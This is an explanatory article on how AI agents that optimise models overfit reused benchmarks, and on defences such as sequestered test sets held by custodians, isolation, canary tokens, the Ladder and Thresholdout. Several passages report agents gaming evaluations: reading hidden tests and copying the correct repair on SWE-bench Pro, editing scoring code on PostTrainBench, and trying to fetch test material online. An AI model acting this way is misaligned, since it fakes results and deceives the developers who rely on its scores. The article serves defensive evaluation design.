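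Small gaps can also be hard to see when the curves stay close. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 validation images and accuracy around 94%, the highest score among 200 equally accurate, independent candidates would be only 0.9 points too high. The experiment is good evidence against inflation of several points, but weaker evidence against inflation of half a point.

### Where reuse does harm

Inflated scores don't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If every candidate scores 3 points too high, the agent still picks the best one. The damage occurs when the agent replaces a better model with a worse one that scored higher. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this "overtuning" in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They studied automated searches for good training settings and measured how much worse the final choice did on test data than the best choice the search had made along the way.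 Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the largest real improvement.

Suppose an agent starts from a model with a true pass rate of 50%, reaches a true rate of 56% by round 120, and then switches to a model that scores higher on the search set but has a true rate of 54%. The overtuning is 2 points, a third of the 6 points the agent had gained.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had brought almost no real improvement. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the search ended with something worse than its starting point. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

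Small datasets were a large part of the problem. In the data that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, a simple holdout contained only 100 to 1,000 examples, and each search tried 500 settings. More data reduced overtuning, and so did averaging each score over several splits. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, although the effect levelled off. A search set of 2,000 items is larger than any of these holdouts but much smaller than most of the test sets that produced the reassuring results.

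Agents have shown a similar problem on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. In earlier work, agents' results peaked early and then got worse as the search continued, which developers attributed to overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem in *AIRA2* with agents that chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. These agents' average percentile on the human leaderboard was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

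The researchers then fixed the data splits in advance. The agents trained on 80% of the labelled data, a separate process scored every candidate on the same hidden 10%, and the last 10% was used only to choose the final submission. The average rose to 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Choosing the final submission by the reused 10% worked almost as well as choosing it by the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation and that the agents had not overfitted to the validation data. They add that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

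This is partly a difference of terminology. An agent that keeps a candidate because its particular split was easy is selecting on chance. If every candidate has its own split, their errors are closer to independent, which is the case that inflates the best score more in the calculation for 200 candidates. On a shared split, much of the error is common to all candidates. Self-reported scores carry another risk, because a candidate with a bug that produces a perfect validation score will win every comparison and the search will then build on it, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues observed.

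Even with fixed splits, the final submissions ranked about 4 percentile points below those an oracle would have picked using the test scores. In earlier experiments with self-reported scores, such an oracle raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Both figures somewhat overstate what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the test items.

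Public leaderboards add another problem, since developers can decide which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, chance alone will put the top score about two standard errors above the average. Users submit new questions every day, so this can happen without reusing a fixed set of items. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

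Singh and colleagues also measured how much training on data from the site helps. When they raised the share of this data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model would probably keep much of that gain on a fresh sample of questions from the same users, so an optimism gap of zero would not rule out this kind of specialisation.

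### Reliable rankings and unreliable gains

Most of these results are consistent with each other if comparisons between very different models are separated from comparisons between similar ones. Suppose two models differ by 5 points in true pass rate and disagree on 15% of the 2,000 search items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.9 points, so the better model will almost always score higher. Now suppose an agent makes a small edit that changes the outcome on 5% of the items but leaves the true pass rate unchanged. The standard error is 0.5 points, and the edited model will score higher about half the time. Even an edit that lowers the true rate by 0.2 points will look like an improvement about a third of the time. These odds fall somewhat during a run, because the next candidate has to beat a best score that already includes some luck.

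Leaderboards mostly make the first kind of comparison, and the ones that held up best had large test sets. The order of models is less reliable when their scores are close. The models in first and fourth place on the old ImageNet test set were 0.4 points apart, and on the new one the fourth-placed model came first and the former leader came third. Reliable rankings also depend on everyone's scores being inflated by similar amounts, which is why private testing by a few companies does more harm than years of reuse by everybody.

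An agent's loop makes the second kind of comparison in most rounds, and more often as the large improvements run out. Its final score can still be nearly right. In Sun and colleagues' 200-round runs, the optimism gap was 0.43 points, small beside real gains of about 7. But a few large improvements can account for nearly all of such a gain, while many of the other accepted edits have no effect or do slight harm. A developer who reads the agent's log to learn which changes worked, and carries them into the next project, could therefore be wrong about many of them.

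## Choosing the test set and keeping it out of the agent's reach

A developer can measure the optimism gap only with items that played no part in the search. Before the run, someone has to decide what population those items should represent, who will hold them and where they will be kept. These questions arose in clinical trials, medical imaging and machine learning competitions before they arose with AI agents.

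### Who holds the data

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the company developing the treatment, can change the trial while it is running. A sponsor who knew which patients were doing better could let that knowledge influence those changes, even without meaning to. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts that reviews the accumulating results and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that only the committee and its statisticians see results compared by treatment group. The FDA counts such data as unblinded even if the groups are labeled only A and B.

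The committee keeps separate minutes of its open and closed sessions. Its report to the sponsor can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. The FDA may ask for the records after the trial, and it recommends archiving the dataset used for each interim analysis. Trials rarely need to retire data, because each one recruits its own patients. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018) point out in *Data Monitoring Committees* that interim results are harder to keep confidential when they could already support marketing approval. A developer with a promising model and a launch date is in a similar position.

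Makers of medical software have a different problem. Labelled scans are hard to get, so companies want to test each new version on the same ones. In its 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection, meaning software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA discourages this because the software may become tuned to the test cases. For companies that reuse cases anyway, it recommends five controls:

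- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire cases that come from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- Set a small, fixed limit on the number of uses per case.
- Let nobody outside the assessment team, and above all no developer, see more than summary results.
- Log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the results.

The log has to include results that the company never reported, which makes it harder to test ten versions and mention only the best. The FDA also asks for separate results on the cases a company has used before and those it has never used. A higher score on the old cases suggests tuning to them. This check is weak at the scale of the running example, because with 1,000 old and 1,000 new items, the 95% margin on the difference is about 4.4 points either way.

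A large enough collection can avoid most reuse of test data. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a collaboration of American radiology and medical physics societies, publishes most of the scans it receives and keeps about a fifth for testing. By January 2023, it had released about 105,000 imaging studies and sequestered about 20,000 (MIDRC, 2023).

Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023) explain the split in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*. When a batch of scans arrives, a script first looks for patients already in the collection and sends their scans to the same side as the old ones. It sorts everyone else into groups by hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then randomly assigns about 80% of each group to the public side. In a simulation with 5,000 patients, this balanced the two sides better than a plain random split for most categories.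 It didn't help with the rarest categories, such as a racial category with only 15 patients.

Developers never see the sequestered scans. They send MIDRC a finished algorithm, and MIDRC runs it in an isolated computing environment. A report then goes to the developer and the FDA. For each test, MIDRC draws a random sample suited to the task and releases only summary results. The collection grows with every batch, so MIDRC depends less on retiring old cases. If the custodian in the running example had a pool of 20,000 items and drew 2,000 at random for each test, any two tests would share about 200 items. After ten tests, about a third of the pool would be unused.

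Kaggle lets participants reuse the public part of its test sets but limits how many entries they can submit each day. At the end, two entries per participant are scored on the private part, by default the two with the best public scores, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. Even two entries allow a little selection. If they are equally good and independent, the better score on 2,000 private items will be about 0.6 points too high on average. Kaggle keeps the answers and publishes records of every submission, which allowed Roelofs and colleagues to look for overfitting in 120 competitions. The private part stops being a clean test when the competition ends and Kaggle releases the private scores, because people can then use those scores to choose methods.

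A developer with no suitable custodian can now look for one outside the organisation. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to test models as a neutral third party. Some participants give it datasets that nobody else can access, others give it models, and NIST (2026) runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the programme still covers so few of them.

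### What the held-out items should sample

The running example randomly splits 4,000 items from one source and gives half to the agent as its search set. Before the search, any model's expected score is the same on both halves. A gap larger than chance therefore means that the search exploited its own items, through lucky selection, answer recovery or training on them. A random split does not detect anything that both halves have in common. If the whole source was on the web before the base model's training, the model may have memorised both halves equally well. Shortcuts that work throughout the source, like the frequent mathematics answers that Wen and colleagues' agents exploited, will also raise both scores.

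Near-copies on opposite sides of the split make the gap between search and sequestered scores look too small, because an agent that trains on a search item will also do better on its sequestered near-copy. All variants of a problem, and all questions about the same passage, should therefore go to the same half, just as MIDRC keeps each patient on one side.

Some test designers choose items deliberately. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) built a holdout of 68 office-type tasks, favouring those on which six trial models disagreed and dropping those that were too easy. Xiao froze the set under a fixed name and recorded hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits the files. Xiao calls it a stress set, and a pass rate on it does not estimate the pass rate on ordinary office work. The FDA accepts test sets with additional hard cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the tested device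 performs on them.

A different dataset for the same skill can expose shortcuts that a random split misses. But the second dataset may be harder, as Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images probably were, so it helps to score the untouched base model on both. Suppose the base model gets 40% on the search set and 30% on the other dataset, and the agent's final model gets 53% and 41%. Of the final 12-point gap, 10 points were there from the start. The remaining 2 points are the difference between gains of 13 and 11 points, and even they could come from the difference in difficulty, since equal improvements in skill needn't produce equal gains on two datasets.

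Items written after the base model's training cutoff can't have been in its original training data, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classes date splits as "evidence, not proof". A new item may rework an old one, for example. Agents that train models also keep collecting data throughout the run, and *Benchmark Contamination* points out that anyone can acquire a benchmark the same day it was made. The relevant cutoff for the running example is therefore the agent's last download. Training data that the agent writes can also include information from the agent's own model, which is probably newer than the one it is training.

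It is safest to add the test data after the search is over. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had an agent search for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area economic growth. The agent worked with data up to the end of 2016 and tried 661 versions over three runs. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended, and scored each run's final method on it once. The table gives each method's forecast error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

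| Method | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Earlier method, tuned with hindsight | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |

Run 3 was second-best in the search but ended up worse than the simple average. Run 2 kept its lead but lost more than half its advantage. These declines can't all be attributed to overfitting. The last row is an existing method whose settings Shin chose separately for each period, using that period's own results, and its advantage also nearly vanished. The later years may have left less room for improvement. The sample of 36 quarters is also very small, and by Shin's own tests none of the three methods was significantly better than the average.

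The 2017–2025 figures were missing from the agent's workspace, but most of them were already public. Shin warns that the language model may have known something about those years, and a capable agent may guess at a holdout it has never seen. Waiting for future quarters would remove that doubt, but collecting 36 of them would take nine years.

A developer who tests with questions can have new ones written after round 200. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which brings back the problem of using a different dataset. It would be reasonable to spend most of the budget on a random split, have a few hundred questions written afterwards as a check, and score the base model on both.

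### Isolating the test set, step by step

A rule against reading the test set does little if the file is on the agent's machine. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs. The agent's container, the isolated software environment where it worked, held the correct repair and the hidden tests. The agent read both, ran the tests, confirmed that the changed files matched the correct version byte for byte, and submitted that version.

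The basic remedy is to have a separate custodian run the agent's finished work somewhere else. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system called SplitBench that also separates running the work from grading it. After the agent has stopped, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed into an evaluation environment and runs them on the test inputs. This environment doesn't hold the expected answers, so submitted code can't find them by searching it. A separate component, called the oracle, then grades the outputs by comparing them with the answers.

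*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) uses an arrangement close to the one in the running example. The agent requests validation scores through a controlled interface and picks one final candidate, which the grader scores exactly once on the test items. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the grader receives only the code history that the agent commits. The agent never learns the verdict, even though it keeps building on the same code for up to 19 further requests.

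A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are easy to send to the custodian. The custodian should supply the scoring code and the question format, because agents on PostTrainBench edited both. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used for weights, can run code when someone opens the file, so the custodian should require a format that can't.

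If a developer offers only remote access to a model, the custodian has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. After one such test, the questions stay secret only if the developer is honest.

File permissions can separate the agent from the test data on a single machine. The research system in *MELD* (2026) keeps test labels and scoring files outside the agents' workspace and restores the protected files before each scoring, so edits to the scorer don't last. Restoring the files doesn't undo a leak, because an agent that has read the labels may have kept a copy. Permissions also work only if the agent has no administrator rights and can't exploit a flaw in the operating system, and these conditions may not hold for agents that can find security flaws.

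*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lets the agent and the grader run on separate machines. Each grading request starts a fresh container, so one submission can't leave anything behind for the next. Each run has its own credential, which ties every logged request to the run that made it.

Network limits stop the agent from looking up test material online. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in mobile apps, the agent tried to do this in 15 of the successful runs without source code, and a filter blocked every attempt. The paper still doesn't count these runs as free of contamination, because the models might have memorised the same material during training, which a filter applied during the run can't prevent.

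An agent that improves models usually needs to download datasets, so cutting off its internet access completely may keep it from doing its work. One compromise is a local library of approved datasets. The custodian, who alone may see the sequestered items, would search each dataset for copies of them before adding it. This assumes that the custodian can recognise reworded copies.

Sometimes neither side will hand anything over, because the developer wants to protect the weights and the custodian wants to protect the items. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to run evaluations when data, models or benchmarks cannot be shared, as ExecutiveGov reports. One technical option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory is unreadable even to the machine's owner. It works as follows:

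1. The two sides agree on a scoring program and inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed statement identifying exactly what it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the statement and then sends the program the key to its own encrypted files.
4. The program decrypts the weights and the items inside the protected area, runs the test and releases only the score.

Both sides then have to trust the chip maker. They also have to assume that nobody can infer the secrets from the chip's timing or power use, and that the program they agreed on can't leak items through its output. The setup also prevents anyone from looking through individual answers when a score seems odd.

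Any of these barriers can fail, so the custodian needs a way to detect failures. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends canary tokens, random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a token from the sequestered folder appears in the agent's log, the barrier has failed. The absence of a token is weaker evidence that the barrier held, because an agent could read the items without repeating the token. The same paper suggests telling an agent to cheat and seeing what it finds. A developer could do this with a fixed budget before the real run, using dummy items instead of the sequestered ones.

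### Public questions and encrypted files

Many benchmarks publish their questions and hide only the answers, but an agent can work out answers for itself. Suppose the 2,000 sequestered questions were public, and the agent ran on a much stronger model than the one it was training and could answer 90% of them. It could train the small model to memorise those answers, and the small model would score about 90% even though no labels had leaked. Wen and colleagues' agents did something comparable when they ran programs to check whether the programs were correct.

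An agent with web access may not have to solve the test questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, describes how such agents can retrieve a page that contains both a question and its answer. Hiding the questions as well as the answers can address this. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, Kaggle does so in its code competitions, where participants have to submit code that can handle inputs they haven't seen.

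Some benchmark makers put the whole test set online in encrypted form. *Benchmark Contamination* lists encryption among its preventive measures, and encryption works against crawlers, the programs that gather web pages in bulk for training data. But people who want to run the benchmark need the key, and if the makers publish it alongside the file or in the evaluation code, an agent can find it there. Any agent that can write a training script can also write the few lines of code needed to decrypt the file. Keeping the key private is better, but if it leaks, the makers can't recall copies already downloaded.

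Labels are an even weaker protection, and a wrong one can mislead an agent, as happened with the BFCL test data labelled "train". A correct label, or even a warning not to train on the file, helps only if the agent reads and obeys it. It is also lost when someone copies the items into another dataset.

### How many items one final score needs

Suppose the custodian scores the agent's final model once on the 2,000 sequestered items, and the model passes half of them. The standard error is 1.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, so the developer can report 50%, plus or minus 2.2 points. The developer doesn't need to correct this interval for the 200 rounds of search, because none of them used these items.

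For a half-width *h*, the number of items needed is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1−*p*)/*h*², where *p* is the pass rate. With *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01 (1 point), this gives 9,604 items, almost five times as many as the custodian has. A half-width of half a point would require 38,416. High pass rates require fewer items. If the model passes 90%, a half-width of 1 point requires about 3,460.

Often the developer mainly wants to know how much the final model improves on the base model. Scoring both models on the same items makes this estimate more precise, because only the items on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on 20% of the items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference has a half-width of about 2.0 points with 2,000 items. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 7,700 items.

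The optimism gap is harder to measure because it compares scores on two separate sets of items. With 2,000 items in each set, the half-width is about 3.1 points, so the 3-point gap in the running example could be chance. A single run would need roughly 100,000 items in each set to detect a gap of 0.43 points, the average that Sun and colleagues found.

These figures assume the items are independent. If they come in groups of five, such as five questions about one passage, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 2,000 items then give only as much precision as about 1,100 independent ones, and the half-width rises from 2.2 to 2.9 points. The interval also applies only to the model the custodian tested. Repeating the same training recipe with a different random seed would produce another model with a somewhat different true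 pass rate.

With only 4,000 items, a larger sequestered set means a smaller search set. Moving 1,000 items from the search set to the sequestered set would cut the final half-width to 1.8 points, but it would raise the standard error of each search score from 1.1 to 1.6 points. The best of 200 equal, independent candidates would then look 4.3 points too good instead of 3.1. That seems a poor trade unless the final figure matters more than the quality of the model.

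The right size also depends on what the developer plans to claim. The FDA asks companies to make their test sets large enough to support each performance claim, including claims about subgroups. If the 2,000 items are split equally among four subjects, each subject has 500 items, and the half-width for each subject is 4.4 points.

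## Limiting what each evaluation tells the agent

The sequestered test set stays reliable because nobody learns anything from it until the search is over. The search set becomes less reliable with each round, because each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. By round 200, the agent has received 200 scores, each with 2,001 possible values, and its final model can fit quirks of search-set items that the agent has never read.

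A developer can slow overfitting to the benchmark by returning less information in each round. The scorer might withhold small score changes, add noise, or report only whether a candidate beat the previous best. Each of these also removes feedback the agent could have used to improve the model.

### How random guesses climb a leaderboard

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the subject. The competition has 12,000 yes/no questions. The host computes the public score from 4,000 of them and holds back the other 8,000. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, drops those with a public score below 50% and takes a majority vote among the rest. The majority vote over coin-flip answers that reached 57% on the running example's search set was an attack of this kind.

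With 200 random lists, the vote should score about 55% on the public questions, and with 1,000 lists about 61%. It still scores about 50% on the other 8,000 questions, because the public scores contain no information about them. The attacker doesn't need to know which questions count towards the public score.

With *k* submissions and *n* scored items, the inflation grows as √(*k*/*n*), so halving the number of submissions reduces it by only about 30%. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because Blum and Hardt's proof still works when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is 2.2 points for 2,000 items.

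### Why no scorer can answer everything accurately

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no scorer with a practical running time can, in general, stay accurate on more than roughly *n*³ questions from an agent, where *n* is the number of test items and each question may depend on earlier answers. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², which roughly matches what efficient methods can achieve. If someone fixes all the questions before drawing the items, the number of questions the scorer can answer accurately can grow exponentially with *n*.

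In the proof, an analyst knows the whole population but not which items the scorer holds. The analyst asks a batch of questions designed so that accurate answers expose one of the scorer's items. Hardt and Ullman borrowed this design from codes that trace a pirated film back to the customer who leaked it. The analyst leaves the exposed item out of later questions and repeats the process until he knows almost all of the scorer's items. He can then easily find a question for which those items are unrepresentative, and the scorer gets it wrong.

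A scorer might learn about the population from the analyst's questions, so the analyst encrypts the parts about items outside the scorer's sample. The result therefore assumes that secure encryption is possible. It also assumes that the items are complex enough for the sample to cover only a small part of the population, which is true when the items are written questions.

For 2,000 items, *n*² is 4 million, although the theorems leave out constant factors. An agent that gets 200 rounds is far below that number, and few agents would behave like this analyst. The result matters mainly because it means no scorer is safe for unlimited use, so a developer has to limit either the number of questions or what the answers reveal.

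### The Ladder: a score only for a clear improvement

Blum and Hardt limit the answers. Their Ladder reports a new score only when a candidate beats the previous best by a set margin, called the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In pseudocode, with higher scores better:

```
best = minus infinity
for each candidate:
    s = score on the search set
    if s > best + step:
        best = s, rounded to the nearest multiple of step
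    return best
```

Suppose the step is 1 point and the best score so far is 50%. A candidate that scores 42% or 50.8% gets the reply "50%", and one that scores 51.3% gets "51%". Scores run from 0 to 100%, so the reported best can rise at most about 100 times, however long the run lasts.

The Ladder avoids the hardness result because it only has to keep the reported best close to the true pass rate of the best candidate so far, rather than estimate every candidate's pass rate. Blum and Hardt prove that its worst error grows in proportion to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Under ordinary scoring, going from 200 submissions to 20,000 would make the inflation from the random-guess attack ten times as large, as long as the inflation stayed small. The same increase would raise the Ladder's error bound by less than a quarter. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can reduce the error below the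 order of √(log(*k*)/*n*), even when all the candidates are fixed in advance.

The guarantee is too loose to use directly in the running example, because with 200 submissions and 2,000 items the bound is about 27 points even at the best step size. Blum and Hardt's simulated attack is more informative. They adapted it to the Ladder by combining only the random lists that had raised the best score. The reported score was then no further from the truth than one would expect for the luckiest of the random lists, which is about 2.2 points for 200 lists and 4,000 items. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker has only a handful of lists to combine.

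The step is hard to choose because a large one hides real improvements and a small one reveals more about the items. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new candidate with the current best on each item and requires a lead of more than one standard error of the difference. If the two models disagree on 5% of the 2,000 items, the lead must exceed about 0.5 points, and if they disagree on 20%, it must exceed 1 point. The test is lenient because a candidate exactly as good as the current best would pass about 16% of the time on fresh items. Blum and Hardt call it heuristic because the candidates depend on the items and nothing corrects for the repeated testing.

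They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 3,600 public items. The Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, this is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary ranking, but not evidence of how much it helps when submissions do overfit.

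The Ladder suggests another reason why reused benchmarks have held up well. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who use a holdout only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous one are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. An agent that logs every score and studies the pattern is using scores the Ladder would withhold, even if it keeps and discards the same candidates.

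Parallel agents weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Nine agents that share notes, like those of Wen and colleagues, amount to one participant with nine accounts. The developer should make all the agents share a single Ladder.

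### Thresholdout: a noisy check on the training score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from a different observation. An analyst already has a score from the training data, and often needs the holdout only to find out whether that score is misleading. Their method, Thresholdout, reveals almost nothing when the two scores agree:

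```
limit = threshold + noise
for each candidate:
    if budget = 0: stop answering
    gap = |holdout score - training score|
    if gap > limit + fresh noise:
        budget = budget - 1
        limit = threshold + fresh noise
        return holdout score + fresh noise
    else:
        return training score
```

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate scores 58% on the training data and 56% on the holdout, Thresholdout will usually return 58%, so the analyst learns only that the gap is small. If another candidate scores 60% and 52%, Thresholdout will usually return 52% plus some noise and use up one unit of its budget. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, which stops the analyst from finding the exact point at which the reply changes and working out the holdout score from it.

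The proof relies on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting the individuals in a database. If a procedure has privacy parameter *ε*, replacing a single item changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. When *ε* is small, neither the replies nor the models an analyst builds from them can depend much on any one item. For Thresholdout, *ε* is at most 2*B*/(*σn*), where *B* is the budget, *σ* the scale of the noise and *n* the number of holdout items. Only large gaps use up the budget, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask very many questions.

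Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no pattern to find. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with random labels and 10,000 random features per example. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This is a fairly ordinary way to build a model, and it uses the holdout for only one round of selection. Without Thresholdout, the classifier scored above 63% on the holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout and a 4-point threshold, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 of the features were truly correlated with the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

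The proof requires far more data than most developers have. To guarantee valid answers to 200 questions, with a budget of seven, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 10 million holdout items. A developer with only 2,000 items could reach the privacy level used in the proof by adding more noise, but the noise would need a scale of about 56 points, which would make the scores useless.

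Dwork and colleagues reply that they never intended the constants in the proof for direct use. In their own experiment, which used 10,000 items and much weaker settings, the method still prevented overfitting. That is a fair defence of the method as a practical tool, but a developer who relies on it has an experimental result rather than a guarantee, and an agent may behave quite differently from the simulated analyst in the experiment.

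Medical researchers have tried Thresholdout on small datasets. In *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021) repeatedly modified and retrained five kinds of algorithm and tested them on the same fairly small test set. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With ordinary reuse, the measured AUC rose well above its true value. Thresholdout reduced this bias, so it can work at realistic dataset sizes, but its noise made the reported values less certain. The FDA summarises the experiment in *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*.

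Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for an alternative that would suit the small samples common in medicine and still detect real improvements. They reduce each test result to a coarse outcome, so the developer's possible choices form a tree. They then divide the allowed error among its branches. To gain statistical power, they require the developer to specify a hypothetical learning procedure in advance. A company that updates a diagnostic model on a schedule can probably do that, but it is harder for an agent that may replace its whole training method in round 90.

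Thresholdout has two other drawbacks in an agent's loop. With a threshold of 4 points, the agent can raise its training score by several points without any real gain and receive no warning, and most improvements late in a run are much smaller than that. The method also requires a training score comparable to the holdout score, but a language model's score on its own training text rarely is. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training score, so a developer could give the agent a practice set of similar items to read and score freely, and use Thresholdout to check those scores against the hidden items.

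### One bit per round

Bertran and colleagues go further than the Ladder and release no scores at all. Their scorer tells the agent only whether each candidate beat the previous best. With the limits used here, the procedure is:

```
best = minus infinity
improvements = 0
for each of at most 200 candidates:
    s = score on the search set
    if s > best:
        best = s
        improvements = improvements + 1
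        return "better"
    else:
        return "not better"
    stop once improvements = 7
```

The agent then knows the search set only through a string of at most 200 yes/no replies, at most seven of which are "better". This makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned.

The count begins with a model that somebody chose before drawing the 2,000 items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any pass rate, limits the probability that the model's score is wrong by more than *h*:

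P(error > *h*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nh*²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with *n* = 2,000 gives *h* = 3.0 points, the half-width for a single planned evaluation. It is wider than the 2.2 points from the usual normal approximation because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the distribution's shape.

If the agent's training data, its random numbers and everything else about it except the replies it receives are fixed, each possible string of replies leads to exactly one sequence of models. Nobody could write out all those models in advance, but the list is determined before anyone draws the search items, so the inequality applies to each model on it. An ordinary correction for multiple testing can then be applied to the whole list.

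The number of models on the list depends on the number of improvements. The first candidate always counts as "better", because there is nothing to beat. For the model at improvement *j*, the other *j* − 1 improvements can fall in any of the remaining 199 rounds. The number of possible histories is therefore

*N*ⱼ = C(199, *j* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For the seventh improvement, this is C(199, 6), or about 80 billion.

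The developer allows a total error probability of 5% and divides it equally among the seven possible improvements, so each gets *δ*ⱼ = 0.05/7. The probability that at least one of *N*ⱼ models has a misleading score is at most *N*ⱼ times the probability for one model. Setting *N*ⱼ · 2*e*^(−2*nh*²) equal to *δ*ⱼ and solving for *h* gives

*h*ⱼ = √(ln(2*N*ⱼ/*δ*ⱼ) / (2*n*)).

| Model | Possible histories | Half-width with 2,000 items |
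|---|---|---|
| Single planned evaluation | 1 | 3.0 points |
| First improvement | 1 | 3.8 points |
| Second improvement | 199 | 5.2 points |
| Fourth improvement | 1.3 million | 7.0 points |
| Seventh improvement | 80 billion | 8.8 points |

The half-width grows slowly with the number of histories, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. Eighty billion possible models make the interval about three times as wide as one model does. Without the cap on improvements, 200 one-bit replies would widen the half-width to about 19 points. If the agent saw full scores, each with 2,001 possible values, the same calculation would give 62 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

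Dwork and colleagues had already used this kind of counting in a method called SparseValidate. It lets an analyst ask any yes/no question about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy exceeds 55%, until a fixed number of answers have been "yes". An analyst whose questions nearly always get "no" learns very little about the holdout.

### A tighter version for pass/fail items

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a pass rate of 50%. When the model passes most items or few of them, its score varies less and the interval can be narrower. Bertran and colleagues therefore give a binomial version for pass/fail scores. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a pass rate *q* explains an observed rate *p̂*:

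KL(*p̂* ‖ *q*) = *p̂* ln(*p̂*/*q*) + (1 − *p̂*) ln((1 − *p̂*)/(1 − *q*)).

The interval contains every *q* for which *n* · KL(*p̂* ‖ *q*) is at most ln(2*N*ⱼ/*δ*ⱼ). If the model at the seventh improvement scores 60%, the interval for its true pass rate runs from 51.3% to 68.3%, so the binomial version narrows it very little. If the model scores 90%, the interval runs from 83.9% to 94.4%.

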